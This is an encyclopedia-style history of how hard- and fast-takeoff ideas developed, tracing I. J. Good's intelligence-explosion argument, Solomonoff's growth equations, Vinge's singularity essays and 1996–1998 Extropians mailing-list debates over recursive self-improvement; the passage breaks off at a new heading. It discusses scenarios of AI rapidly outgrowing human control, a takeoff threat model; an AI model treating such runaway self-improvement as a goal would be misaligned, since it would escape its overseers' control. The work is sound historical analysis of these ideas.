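# Origins of hard-takeoff and fast-takeoff ideas in online futurist and singularitarian communities

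## What takeoff means and where the idea stood in print before the mailing lists

In research on artificial intelligence (AI), a takeoff is the transition from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. Some writers expect it to take decades or years. Others have expected months, days or hours, usually because they think a machine good at designing machines could design a better one, which could then do the same. Between the 1950s and the early 1990s, a few statisticians, computer scientists and novelists published parts of this reasoning. In the late 1990s, contributors to mailing lists and personal websites developed it into a position with its own arguments and vocabulary, and people in AI laboratories now use some of that vocabulary. One difficulty in tracing how these ideas reached the laboratories is that people have used the same few words for several different claims.

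### The terms, and three claims to keep apart

A takeoff usually starts from artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, and it ends in superintelligence. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including scientific creativity and social skills. He left open how it would be built.

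Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI improves the abilities it uses to improve itself. "Intelligence explosion" is an older phrase for a chain in which machines design better machines, each more able to design the next. The Singularity, in the sense most relevant here, is the point at which greater-than-human intelligence makes the future unpredictable, though many people use the word loosely for any runaway technical progress.

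Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, defined hard and soft takeoff in his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*. In a soft takeoff the transition takes years, and people may disagree even about when it began and ended. In a hard takeoff it takes a very short time, "perhaps less than 100 hours", and has no obvious precursors. Later writers more often speak of fast and slow takeoff, which refer only to speed, and they set the thresholds differently. For example, according to AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI safety, the AI researcher Paul Christiano's "slow takeoff" still ends in hyperbolic growth, which would reach infinity at a finite date. On the same site, "foom", slang from a 2008 blog debate, is roughly a synonym of hard takeoff.

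Three claims underlie these terms: that superintelligence will come, that it will come through self-improvement, and that it will come suddenly. The second and third claims both assume the first, but neither implies the other. Human engineers might stumble on a method that takes AI from mediocre to superhuman in a week, with no machine improving itself. Or a machine might improve itself for thirty years at a pace everyone could follow. Christiano thinks an intelligence explosion is very likely and that a slow takeoff is likely too.

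Some definitions of an intelligence explosion include a claim about its speed. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), writing from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, described it as a chain of events by which human-level AI leads "fairly rapidly" to systems far beyond humanity as a whole.

### Good's argument and the missing premise

The self-improvement claim got its standard form from I. J. Good, a British statistician, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He was not the first to expect machines to pull ahead. Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that thinking machines "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", a line that Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, included in a timeline of early ideas. Good himself wrote in an IBM research lecture of 1959 that an "explosion" would clearly occur once a good enough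 machine went to work on designing a better one; Pablo Stafforini reproduces the passage on his website. The 1965 version goes like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
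5. The first such machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century. An article on Gizmodo calls the argument "a simple and elegant proof". The argument is simple, but its conclusion follows only if several assumptions are true.

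Good compared his machine with "any man", a single person. But designing a computer takes a whole industry, with its tools, suppliers and techniques built up over decades. A machine that outdoes every individual designer might add only one very good member to the effort that produced it. For machine design to pull far ahead of human design, the machine (or enough copies of it) has to outdo the industry.

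Good also considered how far above human level the first machine would be. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in August 1962 that building a machine only as intelligent as a person would be pointless, because people can already produce human brains more easily by having children. Good replied that if engineers could build an ordinary mind, it seemed fairly probable that "at double the cost" they could build an ultraintelligent one. He did not derive the figure. He had already made a similar comparison of costs in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). A machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard would come first, one with that of a baby would cost many times more, and a baby Newton would cost only a small percentage more than the ordinary baby. The engineers would then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and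 far more economical one.

The philosopher David Chalmers tried to strengthen this part of Good's argument when he restated it in *The Singularity* (2010). According to the online summary *David Chalmers' "The Singularity"*, his version relies on "extendible" methods, meaning ones that people can push further. If people reach human-level AI by such a method, extending it yields AI above human level. Direct programming and machine learning are probably extendible. Uploading (running a copy of a human mind on a computer) might not be, because people could copy a brain faithfully without learning how to make a better one.

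The largest gap in Good's argument is that he did not specify the return on each round of improvement. Suppose every machine does design a better successor. If each successor is twice as able as the last and each round takes two years, ability grows exponentially, which over a decade or two is dramatic but not sudden. If each round instead takes half as long as the one before (two years, one year, six months and so on), infinitely many rounds fit into four years. And if the gains shrink, so that ability climbs from 1 to 1.5, then 1.75, then 1.875, every machine still designs a better one, but none ever reaches 2. All three cases fit Good's second and third steps, and only a premise about returns can distinguish them.

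He had seen the problem. In the 1962 essay he allowed that there might be a "ceiling" to machine intelligence, and in a note he wondered whether a brain with too many neurons would run into insuperable problems of organisation, as some businesses and countries do. He thought it "odds on" that no ceiling existed. An editor of the volume added a caveat of a different kind, that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even an excellent artificial intelligence would need a very long time with them. (The editor's example was psychical research.)

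Good explained in 1962 that by "explosive" he meant far faster than had ever occurred before in any science, and he pictured fields such as medicine making "giant strides every month". He did not forecast an explosion lasting days. He guessed that it would come in 1978. He also expected machines to improve themselves partly by acquiring new equipment, which somebody has to manufacture and pay for. At ten dollars per artificial neuron, he estimated that simulating a whole human brain would cost about a hundred billion dollars.

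### Solomonoff's equations and Moravec's clock

Ray Solomonoff, who worked on the mathematics of inductive inference, supplied a premise about returns in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). He described a series of milestones, including a machine with roughly one human's problem-solving ability, then one with the capacity of the whole computer science community, then one with many times that capacity. He put about ten years between the first two of these machines.

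For what happens next he wrote two equations. Let *c* be the size of the computer science community, human and artificial members together, and *x* the computing power that a dollar buys, with both equal to 1 at the start. Let *R* be the rate of spending on AI. Then:

dc/dt = R·x

d(ln x)/dt = A·c

In words, money buys artificial researchers, and researchers make computing cheaper. Solomonoff set A at 0.1733 so that a community of constant size 1 would double computing power per dollar every four years, the rate he took as normal. Combining the equations gives

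dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

and because growth now depends on the square of *c*, the community becomes infinite at a finite date for any positive level of spending. With R = 1, which means that a year's spending at starting prices buys the equivalent of the entire human community, he calculated 4.62 years. With a tenth of that spending it takes 11.11 years, and with a hundredth 21.51.

Solomonoff did not believe the infinity, pointing out that such results in science usually mean the equations no longer hold. He settled for a growth factor of at least 100 in the eleven years. The second equation is the fragile one because it assumes that doubling the number of researchers always doubles the rate of progress, however many of the easy improvements they have already made. Solomonoff recognised that this depended on a supply of undiscovered technologies, for which there was only "a faith based on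 performance of the past". The evidence on machines improving themselves was not encouraging either. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had failed to get their General Problem Solver to improve its own methods, and Douglas Lenat had failed to get his program Eurisko to devise good heuristics for itself.

Solomonoff's intervals put about two decades between one human-level machine and a vastly superhuman community. The most explicit mathematical treatment of self-improvement from this period therefore describes a soft takeoff by Vinge's later definition, even though its curve goes to infinity. The change would still have felt abrupt, since Solomonoff compared the result to receiving relativity, automobiles, quantum mechanics, fusion bombs and digital computers in a single year.

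In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec mainly added a timeline. According to a summary hosted by the Social Science Research Council, he extrapolated the growth of computing power since the late nineteenth century and concluded that hardware would support human-equivalent machines within forty years, with human equivalence "just the beginning". He also recast self-improvement as evolution. In a passage reproduced on the quotation site organism.earth, he predicts, without giving a date, that machines will "sooner or later" handle their own maintenance, reproduction and self-improvement without help, and that culture will pass directly from one generation of machines to the next. His extrapolation of computing power gives a date for the start of a takeoff but not its length.

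### Vinge in 1983 and 1993

Vinge came to the subject as a novelist who could not imagine the future past a certain point. In a 2001 interview, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry for "singularity", he recalled a realization he had on a scientific panel in 1982. Soon after a human-equivalent intelligence arrived, things would become very different, and in some sense unknowable, because the creative impetus would no longer come from people. He wrote in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983 that once people create intelligences greater than their own, history will reach a kind of singularity, as impenetrable as "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He added that a writer who wanted to set an intelligible story more than a century ahead would need a nuclear war in between to slow things down. In this passage he discusses prediction, but he doesn't mention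 machines designing machines or estimate how long anything would take.

Ten years later Vinge gave the fuller statement, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), at a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center sponsored jointly with the Ohio Aerospace Institute. He described four routes to superhuman intelligence:

- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent
- large computer networks that "wake up" together with their users
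- interfaces so intimate that the users themselves count as superhuman
- biological improvement of the human intellect

He expected one of them to succeed within thirty years, largely because of the hardware trend, for which he cited Moravec. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He thought amplifying human intelligence was very likely an easier route than pure AI, since the hardest development problems are already solved in humans.

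Vinge gave two reasons for expecting rapid change. The first was that greater-than-human intelligence would speed up progress, and he saw no reason why that progress would not include the creation of still more intelligent entities "on a still-shorter time scale". This argument combines Good's loop with the halving intervals. The second was an analogy with evolution. Animals adapt mostly at the speed of natural selection, while humans can simulate possibilities in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such simulations at much higher speeds would open a comparable gap over humans. He concluded that the change would probably be faster than any previous technical revolution, and that the event that triggered it might surprise even the researchers, who thought they were only adjusting some parameters.

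Vinge came closest to describing a hard takeoff when he asked what happens "a month or two (or a day or two)" after the Singularity arrives. He replied that he had only analogies, chiefly the rise of humankind. Like Good, he offered no premise about returns. For major changes within hours, he cited Greg Bear's story "Blood Music", which was also the only work he listed as an illustration when he defined hard takeoff in 2005. For soft takeoff, he listed a book each by Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil and a novel by Charles Stross. Analogies and a story are thin support for a claim about the pace of real engineering, but he did write in his slides that there were reasons to find a hard takeoff plausible, even likely.

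Vinge was more careful elsewhere in the essay. He separated "weak superhumanity", a human-equivalent mind running very fast, from "strong superhumanity", which is different in kind, and asked whether a thousand years of "doggy living" would add up to any human insight. The question also matters for takeoff speed, because a faster clock alone might not produce better successors. He also wrote that if the Singularity were not coming, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex design work that further progress required. Good's argument depends on machines being able to take over the design of machines, so Vinge had at least named an observation that would count against it.

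### Changing meanings of "singularity"

The word "singularity" had been applied to technology before Vinge used it. In a 1958 tribute, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation in which John von Neumann spoke of accelerating progress approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Vinge thought von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind, whereas his own idea centered on the creation of something smarter than human. He told *Wired* in 1995 that the name refers to things being completely unknowable beyond that point.

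Other people soon used "Singularity" in other senses. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction cites the writer Marc Stiegler, who explained in 1989 that Singularity will occur when technology changes so quickly that the effort to keep up overwhelms people. This is close to von Neumann's sense and doesn't require superintelligence. By 1994 a contributor to *Science Fiction Eye* was mocking enthusiasts who considered microelectronics and genetic engineering doomed industries.

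Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose web documents later did much to develop the case for a sudden takeoff, described this drift in a letter printed in the programmers' magazine *Dr. Dobb's Journal* in March 2000. He wrote that "singularity" first referred to a mathematical function going to infinity, then to the centre of a black hole, then to a breakdown in people's ability to understand the future, and then to infinities again. He reposted the letter to a mailing list in 2001 under the subject line *What is the singularity?*

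People took the last step in two ways. Some tried to calculate a date, for example by working out when computing power would match an estimate of the brain's, which gave 2035. Others, including Yudkowsky ("half-seriously", by his account), asked what happens when computer-based AIs do the research that doubles computing speeds, and got doubling times that shrank from two years to one year, then six months, then three months. The two approaches then merged, and people began to use any graph that rose steeply. World population fits a hyperbola that goes to infinity in 2029, and people confused this with Vinge's idea, although it has nothing to do with intelligence.

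Yudkowsky was campaigning for one meaning of "Singularity", the rise of greater-than-human intelligence and the resulting failure of prediction, and he credited Vinge with the first futurist use, overlooking von Neumann. But the dictionary's dated quotations support the main line of his history. The drift in meaning matters for takeoff because the meanings differ in what they imply about speed. A failure of prediction implies nothing about how long the change takes. An infinite curve suggests a sudden change, at least near the end, while accelerating change could be so smooth that no single year stands out. So someone who said in 1999 that they believed in the Singularity revealed almost nothing about their view of takeoff.

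Vinge's critics made some of these distinctions. In *comments on Vinge's Singularity*, which the economist Robin Hanson collected in 1998, one contributor treated Verticality, Superintelligence and Unpredictability as separate claims. He or she argued against including Unpredictability in the definition, because if nobody can know anything about the world after the Singularity, nobody has a reason to try to steer towards a good one. Another contributor wrote that a simple "resistive term" makes any singularity non-singular, and that in practice such terms always exist. Vinge accommodated this objection in a 2005 talk, where he described a singularity as a place where some regularity is lost, not necessarily one where anything becomes infinite.

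### Mailing lists, and what would show influence

Much of this discussion took place by email. Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to go beyond human biological limits. The Extropians, a mostly libertarian transhumanist movement active from the late 1980s into the 2000s, had an influential mailing list. Every subscriber to such a list received each message and could quote it line by line and object. Hanson's *15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* comes from an exchange to which Vinge contributed a message in 1998. One of the posts disputes the claim of unknowability with the example of a butterfly, which does not understand the world but has a model of it good enough to find flowers and avoid predators.

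Mailing lists also circulated older texts. Vinge had allowed anyone to copy his 1993 essay in full, and it quotes Good at length, so a reader could know Good's paragraph without seeing Good's paper. In September 1999 Robert Bradbury transcribed the whole paper for the web, and Vinge thanked him for it in 2005.

List archives are useful to historians because each message has a name and a date. But dates alone do not show influence, and neither does resemblance. Yudkowsky's shrinking intervals closely resemble the behaviour of Solomonoff's equations, which are fifteen years older, but he does not mention Solomonoff in his letter, and anyone who puts AIs to work on a doubling curve will arrive at the same series. A convincing case for influence needs an earlier dated text that contains the specific claim (the speed, say, and not just the superintelligence), known contact between the later person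 and that text or its author, and the later person's acknowledgement of where the idea came from.

The claim that Moravec influenced Vinge passes all three tests, but only for the hardware forecast. *Mind Children* appeared in 1988, Vinge cited it in 1993 for the hardware trend, and Moravec's pages at Carnegie Mellon University later included a copy of Vinge's essay.

An acknowledgement may not show where a writer learned an idea. Vinge credited von Neumann in 1993, but by his own account he went looking for precursors when he prepared that essay, a decade after he began using the word "singularity". He may have found Good the same way, since he also credited Good in 1993 and the passage from *Omni* does not mention him. MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* also traces the idea to Good and quotes his famous paragraph, though it stops just before the condition that the machine be docile. This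 shows whom the institute regards as the idea's author, but its staff could have learned the argument from the 1965 paper, from Vinge's quotation of it or from a mailing list.

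## What the Extropians mailing list archive shows, 1996 to 1998

Much of the surviving evidence for how people argued about takeoff in the 1990s comes from the archive of the Extropians mailing list, which has a large gap at the beginning. In August 1996, Max More, president of the movement's Extropy Institute, recalled that Perry Metzger had started the list and soon handed it over to others. Muehlhauser dates the launch to 1991, and More wrote in 1999 that the list began "in 1991 or 1992".

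### The archive and its gaps

The list was private for its first five years, partly so that subscribers could speak without their views getting back to their employers. Its managers opened a public archive on the web in the summer of 1996. That August, More told subscribers that no archive existed for the earlier years, and one of them, Tim Freeman, concluded that anything of value from that time was "essentially lost". When Yudkowsky learned of the gap in 1999, he compared it to the burning of the Library of Alexandria. More replied that he had kept practically all of the early messages and believed that at least a couple of others had too. So the messages probably survived in private hands until at least 1999.

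Muehlhauser wrote in 2012 that subscribers had agreed to keep everything before 1998 private, and he uploaded only the later messages. Wei Dai, a former participant who copied the old archive to a new site, noticed that it also held messages from 1996 and 1997 and asked why. The likely reason, based on More's messages, is that the privacy rule ended in mid-1996 and Muehlhauser's date was too late.

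*An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* describes a public explorer that makes the messages easier to search. Its creator reported loading about 130,000 messages that some 2,000 people had written over roughly eight years. Adding the successor list brought the total to about 256,000 messages over 20 years, with a gap of about a year and a half between the two lists, according to a commenter. Most of the messages aren't about takeoff, since subscribers also discussed Mars, cryonics, morality and politics. The page also reproduces Wikipedia's list of notable members, which includes Bostrom, Hanson, Yudkowsky, Kurzweil, the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, though membership alone doesn't show which messages any of them read.

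The dates need some care. The index page for August 2000, headed *Extropians*, lists 1,633 messages with dates running from July 1996 to February 2036. Fortunately the messages that matter most here quote one another, so their order is clear even if a clock was wrong. Hanson also saved some of them on his own website, and his copy of a key message from Vinge has the same sending time as the archive's, to the second, once the time zones are converted. (Wei Dai's site is a weaker check because he copied it from the same archive.)

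Vinge published his 1993 essay during the missing years, and later messages contain hints of what subscribers had already discussed. In November 1996 Hal Finney, a programmer known for his work on cryptography, introduced one objection with the words "As I believe we have discussed before". In a message that Yudkowsky quoted in October 1997, Dan Clemmensen recalled predicting in May 1996 that the Singularity would come within a decade. He made that prediction two months before the public archive opened. An argument may therefore be older than its first appearance in the archive.

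### Yudkowsky's doubling argument

In November 1996 Yudkowsky told the list that a smarter being is better able to invent still smarter beings, and "that's why everything goes to infinity". Hanson replied that this depends on how the difficulty of getting smarter grows with intelligence. The difficulty might grow so quickly that smarter beings take longer over each step, and he thought people knew far too little to rule that out. Hanson had identified the premise about returns that Good left out.

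Yudkowsky answered on 16 November, under the subject line *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*, with an argument meant to make the premise unnecessary. He took only four lines over it. With one implicit step added, it goes like this:

1. Computing power doubles every two years.
2. What matters is the time that researchers experience, so computing power doubles every two *subjective* years.
3. Once the researchers are themselves programs of human ability, each doubling of computing power makes them think twice as fast. (This is the step he left implicit.)
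4. Computing power therefore goes to infinity four years after computer researchers reach human equivalence.

In calendar time, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so this version of Good's loop fits infinitely many rounds into four years. After *n* doublings, 4(1 − 1/2ⁿ) years have passed, so ten doublings, a thousandfold increase, finish about a day and a half before the four years end. If the researchers speed up continuously rather than in jumps, the increase becomes infinite sooner, after about 2.9 years.

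Nothing in this requires a machine to become cleverer. Yudkowsky pointed this out himself, writing that "recursive Moore's Law" was enough to outrun any task, however it scaled up. (Moore's Law is the observation, named after Intel's co-founder Gordon Moore, that chips improve by regular doublings. Michael Lorrey objected two days later that the period was eighteen months, not two years.)

### The objections

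Hanson replied the next day with two numbered sentences. He wrote that computer power does not equal smartness, and that Yudkowsky would need a more detailed argument to show that it doubles every two subjective years.

The first objection misses the argument as stated. William Kitchen pointed out in a reply to both men that evening that the scenario already assumes computers with roughly human intelligence, and that from there an increase in speed is enough. The objection is still a good one against any forecast that uses hardware trends to date the arrival of human-equivalent AI.

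Kitchen thought the second objection was right. Anyone who converts calendar years to subjective years assumes that designers have so far worked at a constant rate, with no help from the machines they design. But designers already used circuit simulators, compilers, thermal analysis and wiring-layout software, and each new generation of computers made these tools better. The number of designers had also grown considerably. The familiar curve already included the effect of all this extra help. Kitchen therefore expected intelligent machines to produce a similar curve, perhaps with a shorter but still constant doubling time. He couldn't rule out a singularity, but he saw no adequate reason to assume one.

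Finney made much the same point on 30 November, arguing that chip design already depended on ever faster computers and that this feedback loop was why progress was exponential in the first place. He added that if everyone thinks ten times as fast, progress may be ten times faster by the clock but is no faster for the people living through it, because "We have just re-scaled the passage of time". This is true, and it limits what the argument can show, because the infinity exists only for somebody watching at ordinary human speed.

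Eugene Leitl argued that progress in computing was discontinuous and already in its "saturation zone". He expected massively parallel machines to bring a jump, after which chip-making would hit its physical limits and everyone would have to wait for nanotechnology. He also complained that memory bandwidth was hardly rising. His home computer of two generations earlier had started in about a second and left him in a programming language, while his current one needed a pile of software before he could start on a problem. He was wrong about saturation, because computing power kept growing for decades, but his complaint about bandwidth shows that different aspects of computing power improved at different rates. He also objected to treating the technological Singularity as a mathematical one.

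### How easily the infinity disappears

None of the objectors put numbers on their doubts, but it is easy to do. Suppose each original two-year doubling consists of a year of thinking, which speeds up with the computers, and a year of building factories, making chips and testing them, which does not. The doublings then take 2 years, 1½, 1¼, 1⅛ and so on. They approach one year but never go below it, so computer speed does not become infinite in a finite time.

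Rising difficulty, which was Hanson's original worry, has a similar effect. If each doubling takes 50% more work than the one before, computing power still becomes infinite, but after eight years. If each doubling takes twice as much work as the one before, the extra difficulty cancels the extra speed, and computing power keeps doubling every two years.

| | Yudkowsky's version | One year of each doubling is physical work | Work rises by half each time | Work doubles each time |
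|---|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years |
| Second | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Third | 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.13 | 2 |
| Fourth | 0.25 | 1.13 | 0.84 | 2 |
| Time to infinity | 4 years | never | 8 years | never |

So Yudkowsky was mistaken that recursive Moore's Law outruns a task however it scales. It does so only if the work needed for each doubling grows more slowly than the machines' speed. If, as Kitchen observed, help from tools and extra designers had been growing for decades while the doubling time stayed about the same, each doubling must have needed more work than the one before. Nobody in the thread had figures for how much more.

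Progress can still be fast without the infinity. In the version with a year of physical work, computing power grows about 256-fold in ten years, compared with 32-fold at the old pace. If physical work takes only a tenth of the original doubling time, later doublings take about ten weeks each, and a thousandfold increase takes a little over five and a half years instead of twenty. Most people would call that a fast takeoff. How much of the work machines can't speed up matters far more for takeoff than whether the curve reaches infinity.

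### What Yudkowsky thought the argument was for

Yudkowsky doesn't seem to have believed in the literal version either. On 28 November 1996, in a message headed *Nanotechnology: Just the beginning*, he introduced the Singularity to someone who had praised nanotechnology in *Fortune* magazine. He used a doubling time of eighteen months, which puts the infinity three years after human equivalence, and dated it to about 2025. That date follows from his figures of 10¹⁷ operations per second for the brain and 10¹² for current computing. The gap is nearly seventeen doublings, or about 25 years, and the last three years bring the total to 28. A few lines later he called these arguments "actually totally implausible". He said they were too optimistic because a dish of bacteria does not outweigh the world after four days, and too pessimistic because bacteria can't think.

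Yudkowsky used the doubling argument because it was easy to pass on. That same week he proposed that the list draft a pamphlet called "History Ends In 2025, If We're Smart Enough", which he wanted to avoid the word "Extropian" unless it was necessary. The first of its fifteen points was that computers double in power every two subjective years, which he called the easiest argument to understand and an attention-catcher. A subscriber writing as Twirlip of Greymist answered on 1 December that it was also the easiest to doubt. Yudkowsky replied, in capitals, that this was not philosophy but "memetic engineering", meaning designing ideas to spread. Twirlip thought it was bad engineering, because the people most worth reaching were the most likely to think the claim over, and a silly opening would count against everything after it. In another message, Twirlip remarked that some people might find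 the strong concept of the Singularity "more cultish than general extropianism".

That second message also quotes Yudkowsky as writing that he first encountered the Singularity in Vinge's postscript to the short story "Bookworm, Run!" (which Yudkowsky called "Run, Bookworm, Run!"). This is good evidence that he took the concept from Vinge, but it doesn't show whether the doubling argument was his own.

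On 18 November, two days after the four lines, Yudkowsky announced a web page called *Staring Into The Singularity* and told the *Fortune* interviewee that it expanded on the argument. By October 1997 he was less sure of the step about thinking speed, writing that "it could go either way." He conceded that nanotechnology might exist for years before anyone solved the problems of fast minds, and that a person whose neurons ran at electronic speeds might fall over in convulsions.

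### Hanson asks Vinge for a precise claim

Hanson was frustrated by arguments of this kind, so in 1998 he organised a formal discussion of Vinge's ideas. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, he wrote that conversations about the Singularity rarely stayed on one topic long enough to examine it. He invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's writings, including Good, Moravec, Minsky and the physicist Freeman Dyson. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied. Anyone could then join the discussion on the Extropians list from 6 to 20 September.

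More had also objected to Vinge's timing, and Vinge had answered that machines can run simulations faster than brains can. On 7 September Hanson responded to this claim, which he took to mean that rates of progress increase with the speed of the processors doing the work. He objected that progress sped up greatly over the hundred thousand years before the twentieth century, even though the only processors, human brains, ran at the same speed throughout. He added that over the last century computers had become enormously faster without much increase in the rate of economic growth. Even if the relationship held, he argued, Vinge would still have to say how much a given increase in processor speed would accelerate progress.

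Finney replied the same day, in a message that Hanson later selected for his website. Finney suggested that computers might be too weak to matter until they passed some threshold. If total computing power later became thousands and then billions of times greater than that of all human brains, and machines had problem-solving methods as good as people's, then problem-solving ability might grow by a similar factor. Hanson granted this for the sake of argument, and replied that if computing power kept growing at its then-current rate even after it dominated the economy, the economy would double about every two years. That would be extraordinary by historical standards, but he wasn't sure it was fast enough to be what Vinge had in mind.

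Finney also imagined laboratories producing ideas far faster than society could absorb them, so that some people raced ahead while others hung back. Hanson thought economic growth had long worked this way. There had always been more ideas than anyone could put to use, he thought, and the rate of absorption had long been a limit.

By 11 September Hanson had lowered his hopes, writing that if Vinge could not or would not defend his claims, he would be content with a consensus that Vinge "hasn't supported his vision with a coherent analysis". Yudkowsky answered that Vinge was busy and that an analysis from Yudkowsky himself would count just as well. He thought Vinge was correct but too abstract, and that a debate needed a specific model with assumptions people could challenge. Hanson agreed that critical analysis was needed but wanted to hear Vinge's. He considered Yudkowsky's assumptions too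 unusual to stand in for what Vinge probably meant.

### Vinge's hard and soft takeoffs

Hanson forwarded Vinge's answer to the list on 16 September. Vinge reduced his position to two claims: that a few more years of technical progress could plausibly produce superhuman intelligence, and that the progress this intelligence made would be harder to understand than past advances. He wrote that he had specified nothing else about the world that would follow. "For planning purposes" he divided the future into three cases: no Singularity (or none that anyone can recognise), a hard takeoff, and a soft takeoff.

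He connected these with particular routes. AI had a "high possibility of a hard takeoff". Amplifying human intelligence might be slow to develop but explosive once it worked, and it could grow unnoticed out of research that seemed irrelevant to the public. The gentlest route was the one in Gregory Stock's book *Metaman*, in which humanity and its technology merge into one great organism. (Vinge recalled somebody in the audience at a 1982 AI conference saying that this version had happened centuries ago.) Then, calling it foolish to bet, he ranked the outcomes from most to least likely:

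1. a very hard takeoff "with fine-grained distribution"
2. no Singularity, because people never get beyond present software engineering and fail to manage complexity
3. amplified human intelligence, tied with the *Metaman* scenario

Vinge gave no probabilities, so he may have thought even his top-ranked scenario was much less than 50% likely. He ranked second the possibility that no Singularity would happen. The top scenario involved fine-grained distribution, by which he meant large systems of many small, interacting processes, which had impressed him since 1993. This differs from the picture people now tend to associate with hard takeoff, in which one machine rewrites itself.

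The message contains the earliest dated use of "hard takeoff" found so far. "Soft take-off" appears about a month earlier, in Hanson's own comment for the discussion, which contrasted Vinge's view with a "soft take-off" lasting "about a century". Hanson told the list on 17 August 1998 that the comments were already online. Neither term was likely new. Hanson put "soft take-off" in quotation marks, apparently as Vinge's phrase, and Vinge used both terms without explaining them, which suggests he had used them before. Kevin Kelly's *Singular Visionary*, the 1995 *Wired* interview from which some of Hanson's other quotations come, does not contain the phrase Hanson quoted. Its origin remains untraced, but it may come from a talk or from the missing years of the list.

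Yudkowsky announced his essay *Singularity Analysis* on 7 September 1998, nine days before Vinge's message. The essay's first section discussed whether human-level AI implies superhuman AI. The surviving text uses "takeoff", but it may be a later revision, so it can't establish that he used the word before Vinge's message.

The meaning of "soft" was not settled either. In Hanson's quotation a soft takeoff lasts about a century, but by 2005 Vinge was using the term for a transition that takes years. A twenty-year transition could therefore be called hard under the 1998 usage and soft under the 2005 one.

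### Hanson gives up on Vinge and turns to Yudkowsky

Hanson replied to Vinge's message within about half an hour. "O.K. Uncle," he began, conceding that he had been wrong to expect a specific concept with an analysis behind it. He wrote that Vinge seemed to mean by "singularity" only that big changes will come when there are superhumans. He complained that Vinge also had dramatic opinions about how soon this would happen and how quickly things would change afterwards, but was unwilling to elaborate on or defend them. He thought the same of Drexler, who had written at length about nanotechnology but, as far as Hanson knew, had not publicly defended his opinions about how fast it would change the world.

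This was a little harsh, because Vinge had given a reason when he compared fast simulation with slow natural selection. But he had not said how much faster progress would get, and his only later message in Hanson's selection is about whether "horizon" would be a better word than "singularity". In September 1998, then, Vinge, who had popularised the Singularity, ranked a very hard takeoff as the most likely outcome without having given the list a worked-out argument for its speed.

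Two days later Hanson turned to the doubling argument in *Staring Into The Singularity*, which he called the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive economic growth. He wasn't sure what was supposed to drive the doublings, so he tested two readings. If it was the thinking power of all humanity, the tripling of the human population since 1930 should have shortened the doubling time of computer hardware by a similar factor, and it had not. If it was only hardware research effort, the doubling time should have fallen in proportion to the growth in the number of researchers. He didn't think it had, though he asked whether anyone had figures. He also argued that doubling the number of researchers next year would not halve the doubling time.

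This is good evidence that adding researchers brings diminishing returns. It is weaker evidence about speed, because two people at normal speed are not equivalent to one person at double speed. They get in each other's way, and they can't work simultaneously on steps that must be done in order. The same day, Damien Sullivan raised an objection that avoids this problem. He wrote that engineers use each chip to help design a faster one, and that even paper enhances the mind by freeing part of it for other work. He considered the next step in this history obvious, then asked, "But would it be explosive, as opposed to exponential? I don't see why."

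Yudkowsky replied to Hanson within three hours and gave up the argument. He wrote that the passage illustrated positive feedback and was "not a technical argument in favor of it". He said recursive Moore's Law was implausible, because nothing justified assuming that the doublings would continue for ever or that AIs would have exactly human abilities. He still held the more general view that once technology can improve intelligence, the rate of progress depends on how much progress has already been made, and that this kind of feedback tends to run to extremes. He also thought the illustration was too pessimistic, because it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any improvement in intelligence itself.

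Yudkowsky then made a much stronger claim. He thought he could produce an intelligence with superhuman scientific and technological abilities within five years, given computing power equal to a human brain's and a project on the scale of the one that built the atomic bomb. The Singularity would follow "somewhere between one hour and one year later". That range includes both a hard takeoff, by Vinge's later threshold of a hundred hours, and a transition that governments would have months to notice. Yudkowsky relied on Drexler for the speed of the hardware, describing his own grasp of nanotechnology as an amateur's, and offered in return to reassure Drexler about the software. He knew of nobody who understood all the fields well enough to project the whole curve. For his own subject, he referred Hanson to his other posts that month, which described an AI that gains computing power by making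 its own code more efficient and uses it to look for the next improvement. Hanson was still disputing that model with him on a blog ten years later.

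## The argument for a sudden takeoff in the web documents of 1998 to 2001

Yudkowsky referred Hanson to posts that drew on two web documents, which Yudkowsky had announced on 7 September 1998. *Coding a Transhuman AI* described a design for a thinking machine. In a shorter essay, *Singularity Analysis* (1998), he used that design to work out how the machine's ability would rise. Together they described a mechanism for hard takeoff that did not depend on faster chips, because the AI would improve by making better use of the chips it already had.

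Max More prompted both by doubting, in his comment for Hanson's discussion, that human-level AI would lead quickly to anything much smarter. Yudkowsky credited More when announcing the design. He recalled trying to list every principle that would affect an AI's path and realising at about three in the morning that the list should be its own page. About an hour later he posted long extracts from the essay to the Extropians list, under the heading *Human AI to superhuman* (1998). The extracts match the text that survives on the web, so the essay's central model dates from 1998, even if he revised other parts later.

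### A program that understands its own code

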